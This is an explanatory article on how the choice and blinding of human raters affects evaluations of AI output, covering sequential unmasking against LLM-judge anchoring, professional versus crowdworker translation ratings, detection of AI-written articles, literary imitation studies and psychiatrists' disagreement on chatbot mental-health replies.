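Forensic examiners face a similar problem. They have to look at both the fingerprint from a crime scene and the suspect's, but seeing the suspect's first can affect which details they notice in the other. The FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in its investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official review found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error.

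Itiel Dror, who studies bias in forensic science, and his colleagues developed linear sequential unmasking to prevent this. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes the steps. The examiner first studies the crime-scene print alone and records its distinctive features, and only then sees the suspect's print. After that, the examiner can make only limited changes to the first analysis and must document them.

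An expanded version covers other kinds of evidence. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should see only information relevant to their task. They should examine the evidence itself first, then the remaining information in order, starting with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In *Biased and Biasing*, Dror gives the example of a detective who watches camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

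### A rater and an LLM judge's score

Some direct evidence shows that people follow a machine's score even when it is meaningless. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, each shown with a random similarity score that had supposedly come from the software. They thought faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal's. Judging faces differs from judging text, but a rater who is unsure about an answer has the same temptation to trust the score.

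Sequential unmasking would let the rater use an LLM judge without losing the independent rating. The rater might be, for example, a nurse who scores the accuracy, from 1 to 5, of a chatbot's answer about fever medicine for a child.

| Step | What the nurse sees | What goes in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question, the answer and the rubric | A score of 4, with reasons, which the nurse can no longer edit |
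| 2 | The judge's specific objection that the dose is for adults | The nurse checks the dosing guidance, finds that the objection is right and adds a revised score of 2 |
| 3 | The judge's general comment that the answer is "careless" | No change, because there is nothing to check |
| 4 | The judge's score of 1 | No change, because the score adds no new fact |

The nurse never sees the chatbot's name because it isn't needed for the rating. The judge's score comes last because it is the strongest anchor and the hardest item to check. The nurse may still change the rating after seeing the score, but has to justify the change with something in the answer rather than with the score itself.

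The revised human score of 2 is the better guide to whether the answer is safe. But the developer should use the original 4 in any test of how well the judge agrees with people, including tests that let experts check their ratings against LLM judges. Using the 2 instead would shrink the apparent disagreement from three points to one.

The log also provides a way to test whether the judge helps. Suppose raters work through 100 answers with known errors and change 20 verdicts after seeing the judge's comments. If 14 changes correct a mistake and 6 introduce one, the comments add a net 8 correct verdicts. If 8 correct a mistake and 12 introduce one, the raters would have had 4 more correct verdicts without the comments.

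The method takes longer, and raters may rush the first step if they know help is coming. Showing the judge's comments on only a random half of the answers would make this less likely, as long as raters can't tell in advance which answers will have comments. Raters may also keep their first score because they don't want to admit a mistake. The log can also show this, if they often reject objections that turn out to be correct.

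## Trained and untrained raters of translations and generated text

Evaluators who hide scores and labels from raters still have to decide who the raters should be. Some of the best evidence on this choice comes from machine translation, where professional translators and crowdworkers have scored the same translations on the same scale.

In 2018, Hassan and colleagues claimed that their system translated Chinese news into English as well as people did. They had asked bilingual crowdworkers to rate its output and a professional's translation, and found no significant difference in the ratings. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) points out that the studies supporting the use of crowdworkers had tested older, weaker systems. It takes more skill to notice that a fluent sentence has the wrong meaning than to spot a garbled one, which most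 people can do.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators re-rate entries from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) 2020 competition. They used 1,418 passages of English news translated into German and 2,000 passages of Chinese news translated into English. They compared ten sets of translations for each language pair. People had produced three of the German sets and two of the English sets, but the raters didn't know which.

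### Scoring a translation by its errors

The professionals used a scheme called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), in which raters mark errors instead of choosing a score.

1. The rater reads a passage of one or more sentences beside the original, with the rest of the document visible.
2. The rater highlights each error, up to a maximum of five.
3. Each error gets a category, such as accuracy, fluency, terminology or style.
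4. Each error also gets a severity. A major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar, a minor one is an imperfection, and a neutral one is a matter of taste.
5. The researchers add up penalty points: 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor one, 0.1 for minor punctuation and 0 for a neutral mark. A passage too garbled to analyse gets 25.

The final score is the average from three raters, and lower is better.

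Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, give an example from a Chinese article about tourism revenue in Singapore. One system wrote "Return to the level of about 50% to 52% before the new crown epidemic".

| Marked words | Category | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "new crown" | Accuracy (mistranslation) | Major | 5 |
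| "Return to" | Fluency (grammar) | Minor | 1 |
| Total | | | 6 |

"New crown" is a literal translation of the Chinese abbreviation for the novel coronavirus. Another system's translation of the passage contained three minor errors and scored 3.

The ranking depends partly on the weights. Freitag and colleagues tested several sets of weights on 10,000 random resamples of the passages to find the set that most reliably reproduced the full ranking. The weights they chose did so in only 39% of resamples for German and 28% for Chinese, so the order of closely matched systems is uncertain.

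### Where the human translations landed

The original WMT ratings used different raters and a different method from the new ones. For German, a mix of researchers and translators had scored the output from 0 to 100. For Chinese, crowdworkers had compared the output with a human translation in English, without the Chinese original. To separate the effects of these two differences, Freitag and colleagues also had crowdworkers and a second group of professionals score the translations from 0 to 6. The table shows the ranks of the human translations and some of the machine translations.

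| Translation | Original WMT ratings | Crowdworkers, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, human B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, human A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, human P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| German, OPPO (machine) | 2 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Chinese, human A | – | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese, human B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Chinese, VolcTrans (machine) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese, THUNLP (machine) | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

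Under MQM, every human translation ranked above every machine translation. In the original ratings, the only rated human translation from Chinese had ranked last of nine.

The two middle columns use the same scale, so comparing them shows the effect of the raters. For German, crowdworkers and professionals nearly agreed on the best human translation (5.31 and 5.16), but professionals rated the best machine translation much lower than crowdworkers did (3.95 and 5.11). The Chinese comparison isolates the effect of the raters less well, because crowdworkers rated each passage once and professionals rated it three times.

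Linguists produced Human P by paraphrasing an existing translation as heavily as they could, so it was accurate but far from literal. Professionals ranked it above every machine translation, but crowdworkers ranked it below two of them. Freitag and colleagues think crowdworkers prefer literal translations because those are easier to check.

The last two columns show that switching professionals from simple scores to MQM swapped two neighbouring German systems and broke one tie among the Chinese ones. The rankings are similar partly because the researchers favored weights that matched the professionals' simple scores. Even so, the choice of raters seems to have affected the ranking much more than the choice of method did.

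For individual passages, the method mattered more. Agreement between pairs of professionals rose from 0.30 with simple scores to 0.58 with MQM for German, and from 0.17 to 0.41 for Chinese. The researchers grouped MQM scores into seven bands to make this comparison, and different bands might have given a different gain. MQM also cost three times as much as simple scores. Simple scores from professionals cost about the same as those from crowdworkers, so a developer who only wants to rank systems could get most of the benefit by hiring professionals and still using simple scores.

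Crowdworkers' disagreement with MQM doesn't prove that they were wrong, because professional raters might share the tastes of the professionals who wrote the human translations. But shared taste seems unlikely to be the main explanation, because most of the gap between human and machine translations came from accuracy errors, which are less a matter of taste than style is. These errors, such as mistranslations and omissions, made up about two-thirds of the gap for German and nearly three-quarters for Chinese.

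The raters differed in strictness despite their professional training. The harshest of the six Chinese–English raters gave 79% more penalty points than the most lenient. Each rater scored all ten translations of the same documents, so any rater's harshness applied to every system.

In an earlier version of the paper, Freitag and colleagues estimated that a study would need 951 MQM ratings per system for German and 3,720 for Chinese to put about 95% of system pairs in the same order as the full data. With a fixed budget, rating three consecutive sentences from many documents worked better than rating longer passages from fewer documents.

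### Marking two translations side by side

WMT adopted MQM in 2021. Song and colleagues later tested whether professionals would mark errors better if they saw two translations at once. They used news from the 2023 competition and five pairs of systems for each language pair. The same three translators rated each translation both alone and beside another.

| | Chinese, one at a time | Chinese, side by side | German, one at a time | German, side by side |
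|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between raters (α) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Errors in wording shared by both translations that the rater marked in both | 26.8% | 67.5% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Passages with tied scores | 7.4% | 16.6% | 6.9% | 11.5% |
| All errors marked | 13,275 | 9,779 | 9,977 | 9,457 |
| Major accuracy errors marked | 2,120 | 3,027 | 1,652 | 1,695 |

When raters saw two translations at once instead of separately, agreement improved but remained low. The largest gain was in consistency, meaning that raters marked a flawed phrase in both translations if it appeared in both. Raters who saw the translations separately often marked it in only one, which unfairly penalised one system. Much of this gain is unsurprising, because a rater who sees both translations can easily copy a mark across, but it does make the comparison fairer.

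Consistency also rose by about 20 percentage points between translations that never appeared together. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the raters' standards. The translators' added experience could also explain the rise, because they had rated single translations in 2023 and rated them side by side in 2024.

For Chinese, raters marked fewer errors in total but 43% more major accuracy errors. They had previously labelled some of these as terminology or style errors. But when the researchers checked 50 passages from one system, they also found many accuracy errors that the raters had missed the first time. A second translation can help raters notice errors, because if two versions of a sentence mean different things, at least one is probably wrong.

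Marking errors side by side took about 20% more time per translation than standard MQM. Simply choosing the better translation took about 60% less time and ranked the systems the same way in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was a German pair in which the preference was too weak to rule out chance.

### Short training

Crowdworkers also miss many flaws in other generated text. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, Li, Wu and colleagues compared crowdworkers' ratings of news summaries with those of people who had developed summarisation systems. Depending on the aspect of quality, crowdworkers caught only 17% to 30% of the summaries that the developers rated 3 or lower out of 5. GPT-4, now an old model, caught 43% to 71%. Even the developers sometimes accepted summaries with spelling mistakes as fluent.

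One cheap remedy would be to train crowdworkers for a few minutes. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested this by asking workers whether a person or a model had written a text, a task with right answers. They first had 780 untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform, each judge five stories, news articles or recipes. Accuracy was 57.9% when the model was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

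The workers' reasons help explain this. They commented on form, such as spelling and tone, almost twice as often as on content. Some took spelling mistakes as a sign of a human writer and others as a sign of a machine.

Another 1,170 workers received one of three short trainings before judging GPT-3's texts.

| Training | What workers did first | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50% |
| Instructions | Read that repetition and factual errors are useful clues, while grammar, spelling and style can mislead | 52% |
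| Examples | Judged three texts and saw the right answers with explanations | 55% |
| Comparison | Picked the machine's text from each of three pairs, with the same feedback | 53% |

Only the examples produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy, and it wasn't significant for stories, news or recipes separately. The examples also led workers to focus more on content, with the share of comments about it rising from 25% to 50%, and made them more confident. The share of "definitely human" or "definitely machine" answers rose from about 50% to 65%, while accuracy rose by only five points, so a developer who judged the training by workers' confidence would overestimate its benefit.

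Clark and colleagues still recommend examples over no training, because examples give raters a realistic idea of what models can write. Longer training may help more. Clark and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ippolito and colleagues in which trained raters identified GPT-2's text 71.4% of the time, though that study used different texts and a different procedure.

### English teachers and frequent ChatGPT users

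Other researchers looked for raters who already had the skill. *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowdworkers with English teachers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites the teachers as an example of the expert raters that researchers had come to need for telling human text from machine text. But the crowdworkers spent only seconds on long texts, according to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). The teachers may therefore have done better partly because they read the texts properly.

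Russell and colleagues tried to prevent careless reading by hiring freelancers at $2 per article and asking them to explain each verdict in a paragraph. The articles were nonfiction and under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times*, and a model wrote another article for each one with the same title and subtitle.

In the first batch of 60 articles, four people who didn't use language models for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones. Five people who often used models for writing labelled 93% of the AI articles as AI and only about 4% of the human ones. Neither group received training or feedback. The first group was nearly at chance but rated its confidence at 4.0 out of 5, close to the second group's 4.4.

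The five frequent users then judged 300 articles by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-Pro and human writers. Their majority vote was wrong on only one article, even though some of the AI articles came from a model instructed to avoid the clues the raters relied on.

Individual raters were less dependable than the majority vote. One caught only 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones, after mistaking contractions and slang for signs of a human writer. Another wrongly labelled 30% of the human articles as AI in the batch that included Claude's work. The majority vote corrected these errors because the raters looked for different things, such as stock vocabulary, unnatural quotations or groups of three. If all five had relied on slang, they would have made the same mistakes. If five raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 99% of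 the time.

Limited evidence suggests that frequent use creates this skill. The researchers noticed that one frequent user did almost perfectly, then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did well. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but results from nine people can't show whether people learn the skill by using the models or whether those who already judge prose well are more likely to use them for editing.

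Recognising AI text is also different from judging its quality, especially for literary prose, where trained writers may apply their own standards. Recognition can even interfere with that judgement, because a frequent user who recognises a chatbot's style is no longer rating blind and might penalise the text, much as people do when it is labelled as AI-written.

### What a claimed credential selects

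Crowdwork platforms let researchers filter workers by what they say about themselves. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, tested one such filter with a task on the pronoun "they". Each rater read 48 Reddit comments and decided whether "they" was plural, was generic (as in "any expert worth their salt") or referred to one specific person.

| Raters | Number | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers who claimed skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
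| Crowdworkers without that claim | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

Choosing crowdworkers who claimed "English language" as a skill made no useful difference. The platform, Prolific, didn't offer linguistics as a category, and someone could reasonably take "English language" to mean speaking English well. All the crowdworkers were native speakers, so on that reading the filter could hardly distinguish between them. They also had a reason to claim skills, because each one can qualify them for more paid work.

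The students did better than the crowdworkers even though English was their second language. Their teachers' assessments may have been a better guide than self-description, but with only seven students, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with this pronoun.

What raters say about themselves is sometimes useful. Russell and colleagues also relied on freelancers' self-descriptions, but they asked about a specific habit, using language models for writing, and checked the answers against the freelancers' performance on 60 articles.

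### What a qualification test measures

A qualification test asks people to rate items with known answers before they start work, but doing well on those items may not require the skill the developer needs. Freitag and colleagues' crowdworkers had passed a proficiency test, yet their ratings still differed sharply from those of professionals. Clark and colleagues used a common platform filter, recruiting only people who had completed over 1,000 tasks with more than 95% of their work accepted. They also rejected 18.6% of participants, mostly for poor explanations. These checks select people who follow instructions, but those who passed still couldn't recognise GPT-3's writing.

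Hartmann's results show how screening can remove good raters. After collecting the ratings, Hartmann dropped self-described experts and students who scored below chance on comments that could only be understood by opening the surrounding Reddit thread, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. This left 18 of the 41 crowdworkers and two of the seven students. Given the other published scores, the five rejected students must have averaged about 76% or more, well above the crowdworkers' average.

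The screen also distorts the cost comparison. Hartmann calculates that 100 usable labels cost $93 from crowdworkers and $69 from students, but treats the labels of crowdworkers who failed the screen as unusable and all the students' labels as usable. Screening the students the same way would raise their cost to about $241 per 100 usable labels.

Short tests are also noisy. Suppose one rater is right 69% of the time and another 81%, like the average crowdworker and student here. On a ten-item test with a pass mark of eight, the weaker rater passes 36% of the time and the better one 71%. On a 40-item test with a pass mark of 30, they pass about 26% and 88% of the time. After the test, the developer should measure accuracy on new items, because some people pass by luck and their test scores will overstate how accurate they are.

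A flawed answer key can also cause raters to be marked wrong. Hartmann's instructions listed "everyone" as plural but also classified statements about all members of a group as generic. Many raters followed the second rule and were marked wrong. A developer who used that item for screening could have rejected raters for noticing the contradiction. Asking raters for their reasons would help before treating a wrong answer as a lack of skill.

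## Writers and general readers judging literary prose

Raters can check a translation against the original text, but they have no comparable standard for judging whether a paragraph of fiction is well written. If trained writers and other readers disagree, one group may be wrong, or the two may like different things.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared human and AI imitations of 50 well-known authors. Trained writers mostly preferred the human imitations, while general readers thought the AI ones were slightly better written. But after the researchers trained a model on the authors' books, both groups preferred its imitations.

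### Imitating 50 authors

The trained group consisted of 28 writers, nearly all of whom had or were studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The researchers paid them $75 per imitation and set no time limit. Three writers imitated each author, which produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words.

For each imitation, the writer received 20 passages by the author, a description of the author's style and a summary of a real passage to recreate. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt. All three models date from 2024, so newer ones might do better.

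The researchers paired each human excerpt with an AI version of the same passage. Three of the 28 writers and 19 of 516 general readers judged each pair. The writers never judged their own work, and the general readers were college-educated Prolific workers in the UK and US. To judge quality, the judges chose the better-written excerpt. To judge style, they also saw the original passage and chose the excerpt closer to the author's voice. Both tasks were blind.

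The researchers preregistered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis beforehand. They later switched to a simpler statistical model because the planned one didn't run reliably, and they recruited far more general readers than the 120 they had planned.

### What the odds ratios mean

| Comparison | Trained readers: odds ratio | Trained readers: chose AI | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: chose AI |
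|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting, style | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Prompting, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Fine-tuning, style | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |
| Fine-tuning, quality | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |

The odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages because the analysis counts every choice twice, once for each excerpt, and divides the odds that the AI excerpt wins by the odds that the human one wins. If the AI excerpt wins 74% of the time, its odds are 74/26 = 2.85 and the human excerpt's are 26/74 = 0.35, so the ratio is about 8. Chakrabarty and colleagues call this an 8-fold preference, but trained readers chose the AI excerpt about three times as often as the human one.

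The results also varied by model, which the averages don't show. When judging quality, trained readers chose Claude's prompted excerpts 43% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4o's and Gemini's. General readers chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. A developer deciding between Claude and GPT-4o would see a large gap with trained readers and almost none with general readers. However, each model's excerpts were paired with different human excerpts, which could explain part of the gap.

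### Training a model on an author's books

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on chosen examples. The researchers bought the books of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the author's text, without using the test passages. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was compared with all three human imitations of that author.

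The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-4o, so its prompted excerpts are the best baseline. With fine-tuning, its share among trained readers rose from 32% to 74% on style and from 19% to 58% on quality. Among general readers, it rose from 53% to 80% on style and from 62% to 70% on quality.

The result for trained readers on quality is the least certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 64%, and the calculation accounts for repeated choices by the same reader but not for repeated use of the same excerpt. Because there were only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, a few unusually good or bad ones could have shifted the result.

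GPT-4o corrected grammar, awkward phrasing and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned models' excerpts before anyone judged them, while at least one human excerpt still contained a misspelling ("fanatasizing"). The models had also trained on the authors' available books, while the writers had 20 passages and whatever they remembered from their own reading.

Readers preferred the AI text on style in most comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors, and on quality for 28. General readers made 63 of the 72 choices for each author on each question, so these totals are weak evidence about trained readers. The exception on style was Tony Tulathimutte, for whom readers chose the AI text only 18% of the time. Dhillon suggests in UMSI News' *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that Tulathimutte has written too few books to train on and that his internet slang, transgressive humor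 and sudden changes of tone are hard to copy. His style is the more convincing explanation, because the amount of training text made no detectable difference across the 30 authors.

### Clichés and other habits

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to habits that fine-tuning removes. AI-text detectors flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but 3% of the fine-tuned ones. To measure one such habit, the use of clichés, the researchers had Claude list candidates in each excerpt and kept those that two members of the team independently accepted.

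Trained readers were less likely to choose excerpts that the AI detector Pangram scored as more likely to be AI-written. For excerpts from prompted models, the share of words in clichés accounted for about 16% of this link, and three measures of style together accounted for 25%. After fine-tuning, these measures accounted for almost none of it.

That leaves about three-quarters of the link unexplained. Pangram also usually scored human excerpts near 0 and prompted AI excerpts near 1, so its score was almost a label for who wrote the text. The finding that trained readers disliked high-scoring excerpts therefore mostly repeats the finding that they disliked the AI ones, and it doesn't show which habits put them off. A better test would be to edit the clichés out of half the prompted excerpts and see whether trained readers liked those more.

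General readers were slightly more likely to choose prompted excerpts with high scores for quality. They may not have noticed the habits that trained readers disliked, or they may have enjoyed them.

### The reasons readers gave

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) analysed the written reasons that the 28 trained readers and 131 general readers gave for their choices. General readers often praised an excerpt for being clear or flowing well. If it moved them, they tended to say so without explaining how. Trained readers quoted specific lines more often and discussed the narrator's perspective, imagery and rhythm. They also wrote more, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for general readers.

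One pair of excerpts imitated a scene by Tulathimutte in which a man comes out as gay by email. GPT-4o's prompted version compared the following weeks to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them objected to this simile. But trained readers preferred the fine-tuned model's version to the same human one, and admired the AI version's narrative voice. A general reader chose the human version over the fine-tuned one because the AI text was hard to follow and needed rereading, so a preference for clarity doesn't always favor AI.

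Another general reader complained that an imitation of David Foster Wallace had unbearably long sentences. Wallace is known for long sentences, so they would not be a flaw in a comparison of style, though they are still a fair reason for not enjoying the writing.

Longer explanations don't necessarily reflect better judgement. Trained readers earned $7.50 per quality comparison and $10 per style comparison, while general readers earned about $15 an hour. The researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but most people need over a minute to read even two 200-word excerpts, so some general readers could have skimmed without being excluded.

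The companion paper also reports majority votes instead of individual choices, which can make a preference look stronger. With prompting, trained readers individually chose the human text for quality 73% of the time, but a majority of the three readers chose it in 82.7% of pairs.

The companion paper found no significant difference between how writers and general readers judged prose from fine-tuned AI. Chakrabarty and colleagues, with 516 general readers, found that general readers favored this prose more strongly than writers did on both quality (p < 0.0001) and style (p = 0.02). The companion paper probably missed the difference because its sample was small.

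### What happened to the writers' confidence

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. They first sent each writer 15 pairs of excerpts. In ten pairs, a judge had preferred the AI excerpt to the writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred the AI excerpt to someone else's.

Many writers were upset. One had expected to be better at recognising AI text and felt "pretty horrified". Another, who admired Roxane Gay and had felt confident about imitating her, began to doubt their own grasp of language. A third worried that they had rewarded easy reading over originality. One who teaches planned to run students' work through AI detectors. Some writers began to care less about polish and more about writing as a way of thinking.

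They may have lost too much confidence. The researchers showed them only pairs that AI had won, although the trained readers had usually preferred human text to prompted AI text. Choosing an AI excerpt wasn't necessarily a mistake either, since they were asked to pick the better writing, not to identify its author. But the results gave writers who thought they could always recognise AI text good reason to reconsider.

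### Do trained readers know better?

Trained readers agreed with one another more than general readers did. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among more than two raters, ranged from 0.41 to 0.67 among trained readers and from 0.08 to 0.26 among general readers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon take such figures as a reason to use experts for complex, subjective tasks.

However, the agreement could come from shared training rather than better judgement. One interviewed writer compared AI's uniform voice to the uniformity that MFA programmes encourage. Another said that many students arrive having read the same books.

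General readers could have a low kappa even if they shared a strong preference for AI. Suppose each reader had an 80% chance of choosing AI in every pair, which is close to AI's average for style after fine-tuning. Two readers would agree 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 68%, so kappa would be zero. The readers would mostly choose AI but disagree about which pairs were the exceptions.

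The trained readers also had a possible conflict of interest, because they were judging fellow writers' work in a contest against AI. One said in the interviews that "you want to always be picking the person". Blind judging prevents this bias only if readers can't tell which text AI wrote. Some of these writers may have recognised the prompted excerpts, much as frequent ChatGPT users recognised AI articles in the study by Russell and colleagues.

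Loyalty to other writers can't fully explain the results, since trained readers chose fine-tuned AI writing over the same colleagues' work. Fine-tuning may have reversed their preference because it made the writing better by their standards, because it removed the signs that let them recognise AI and mark it down, or for both reasons.

The readers gave preferences and reasons but didn't guess who wrote each excerpt, so the study can't separate these explanations. Asking for a guess after each choice would help, although someone who dislikes an excerpt might guess for that reason that AI wrote it. Using magazine editors who hadn't written any of the excerpts would reduce the conflict of interest, but editors may recognise AI text too.

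Quality may not be a matter of fact, so even unbiased experts may not be right about it. Style is easier to judge because readers can compare each excerpt with the original.

The best argument for trusting trained readers on quality may be that they have read more. Phrases become clichés through overuse, so wide reading helps people notice them. A general reader might enjoy a metaphor in one AI excerpt but tire of it by the tenth. If so, trained readers' judgments would predict what general readers would think after seeing more AI text. Researchers could test this by asking general readers to judge dozens of excerpts by the same model. If their preference for AI lasted, the disagreement between the two groups would look more like a difference in taste.

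### Choosing readers for a purpose

A publisher who wants to predict sales should ask people who buy that kind of book. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of the book-buying public, but they selected these readers for their education, native English and track record on Prolific, not for an interest in literary fiction. Regular readers of Han Kang might judge an imitation of her writing differently.

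The editor of a literary magazine has more reason to ask trained readers, because their standards are closer to the magazine's and their comments could help a writer revise. People who know an author's work well are probably the best judges of whether an imitation captures that author's voice. The study didn't select either group for that knowledge.

None of these readers can judge a whole novel from one short excerpt. Mauk, in *a simple question about ai and art*, asks why tests of AI's literary ability rely so heavily on short excerpts by models trained to imitate particular writers. Chakrabarty and Dhillon say they chose short excerpts because they wanted to isolate voice and quality and because the models couldn't yet sustain a long story without help. They accept that the results don't extend to long works and that MFA writers may not be especially good mimics. How well a writer imitates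 Wallace may also be a poor guide to how well they write in their own voice.

A developer who trains a chatbot on readers' preferences has to decide who the chatbot is writing for. General readers' choices could encourage prose that trained readers find stale, but relying on trained readers could produce prose that other users find hard to follow. The developer could use both groups by having general readers choose between answers and trained readers mark overused phrases.

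Averaging the two groups would hide their disagreement, and which side wins could depend on the mix of readers. In the quality comparisons with prompting, AI's share would be 42% if both groups had equal weight, but 53% if every reader counted equally, with 3 trained and 19 general readers per pair.

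## Psychiatrists rating mental health responses

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found that three psychiatrists often disagreed when rating chatbot replies to people in distress, even after practising together with a shared rubric. This is perhaps more surprising than disagreement between writers and general readers, who may simply like different prose, because the stakes are clearer and psychiatrists share a medical training in how to handle such conversations.

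### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

The researchers wrote prompts about risks such as suicidal thoughts, delusions, substance use and ADHD. They varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. In one prompt, the user says they are drinking more and that hangovers are affecting their work. In a guarded version, the user mentions only a "more... elaborate" after-work routine and bad mornings. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 prompts.

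Three certified psychiatrists, with 4, 13 and 8 years of clinical experience, rated all 360 replies without knowing which model had written them. This produced 1,080 annotations, each with scores from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Beforehand, the psychiatrists spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric, scoring practice examples and discussing their differences.

Higher scores are better on every factor, including the two about harm, where 5 means the rater sees no harm in the reply.

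| Factor | ICC, single rater | Alpha | Average, A | Average, B | Average, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
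| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Every ICC is below 0.40, the cutoff for poor reliability in a common guideline. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores raises them only to between 0.22 and 0.56.

The largest gap was on boundaries, the factor that covers whether a reply makes clear what a chatbot can't do and when the user needs professional help. A's average was 1.69 points higher than C's. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4.

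The negative alpha for boundaries could come from a steady gap in strictness, even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the replies in opposite orders. If A always gave 4 and C always gave 2, they would disagree on every reply, but two scores drawn at random from the whole pool would differ only half the time, so α = 1 − 1/0.5 = −1. The ICC for boundaries was slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' rankings agreed a little.

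Rater C gave the highest harm scores, and on the rubric that Jafari and colleagues used, a higher score means less harm. C therefore saw the least potential for harm in the replies, although Jafari and colleagues write that C saw the most. C apparently found most of the replies safe but inadequate.

The researchers measured disagreement about each reply as the mean distance of the three psychiatrists' scores from their average. If two psychiatrists give a 4 and the third a 5, the mean distance is 0.44. The distance averaged 0.60 for replies about suicidal thoughts, 0.57 for self-harm and 0.46 for ADHD, the lowest. The researchers name suicide and self-harm as the areas of greatest disagreement, although the distance was marginally higher for hallucinations. Still, seven of the ten most disputed replies were about suicide or self-harm. The gap between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant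 but small, at 0.14 points.

### Three clinical outlooks

After the ratings, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes. Psychiatrist A put safety first and asked of each reply, "could this hurt someone?" A generally rated replies well if they avoided harm, even if they missed a chance to do more. Psychiatrist B cared most about whether the user would keep talking and seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply could drive people away. Psychiatrist C stressed cultural context and wanted the chatbot to remind users explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. C reasoned that a chatbot can't know how isolated its users are or whom they can turn to.

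An invented example shows how these outlooks could lead to different scores. A user writes that they moved abroad for work, barely sleep and can't see the point of getting up. They add that their parents tell them to pray more. The chatbot replies that this sounds lonely. It suggests a regular wake-up time and a morning walk, recommends seeing a doctor if things don't improve within two weeks, and gives a crisis number. It doesn't mention that it is an AI.

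| Psychiatrist | Severity of harm | Empathy | Boundaries | Likely reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 4 | The advice is safe, and the reply recommends a doctor |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | The advice is safe but generic, so the user may give up on getting help |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | The reply ignores the move and the family's faith, and has no disclaimer |
| Average | 4.67 | 3 | 3.33 | – |

All three raters could defend their scores to a colleague. A and C agree on what the reply contains, but disagree about whether recommending a doctor is enough or a chatbot must also state its limits.

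### What an average leaves out

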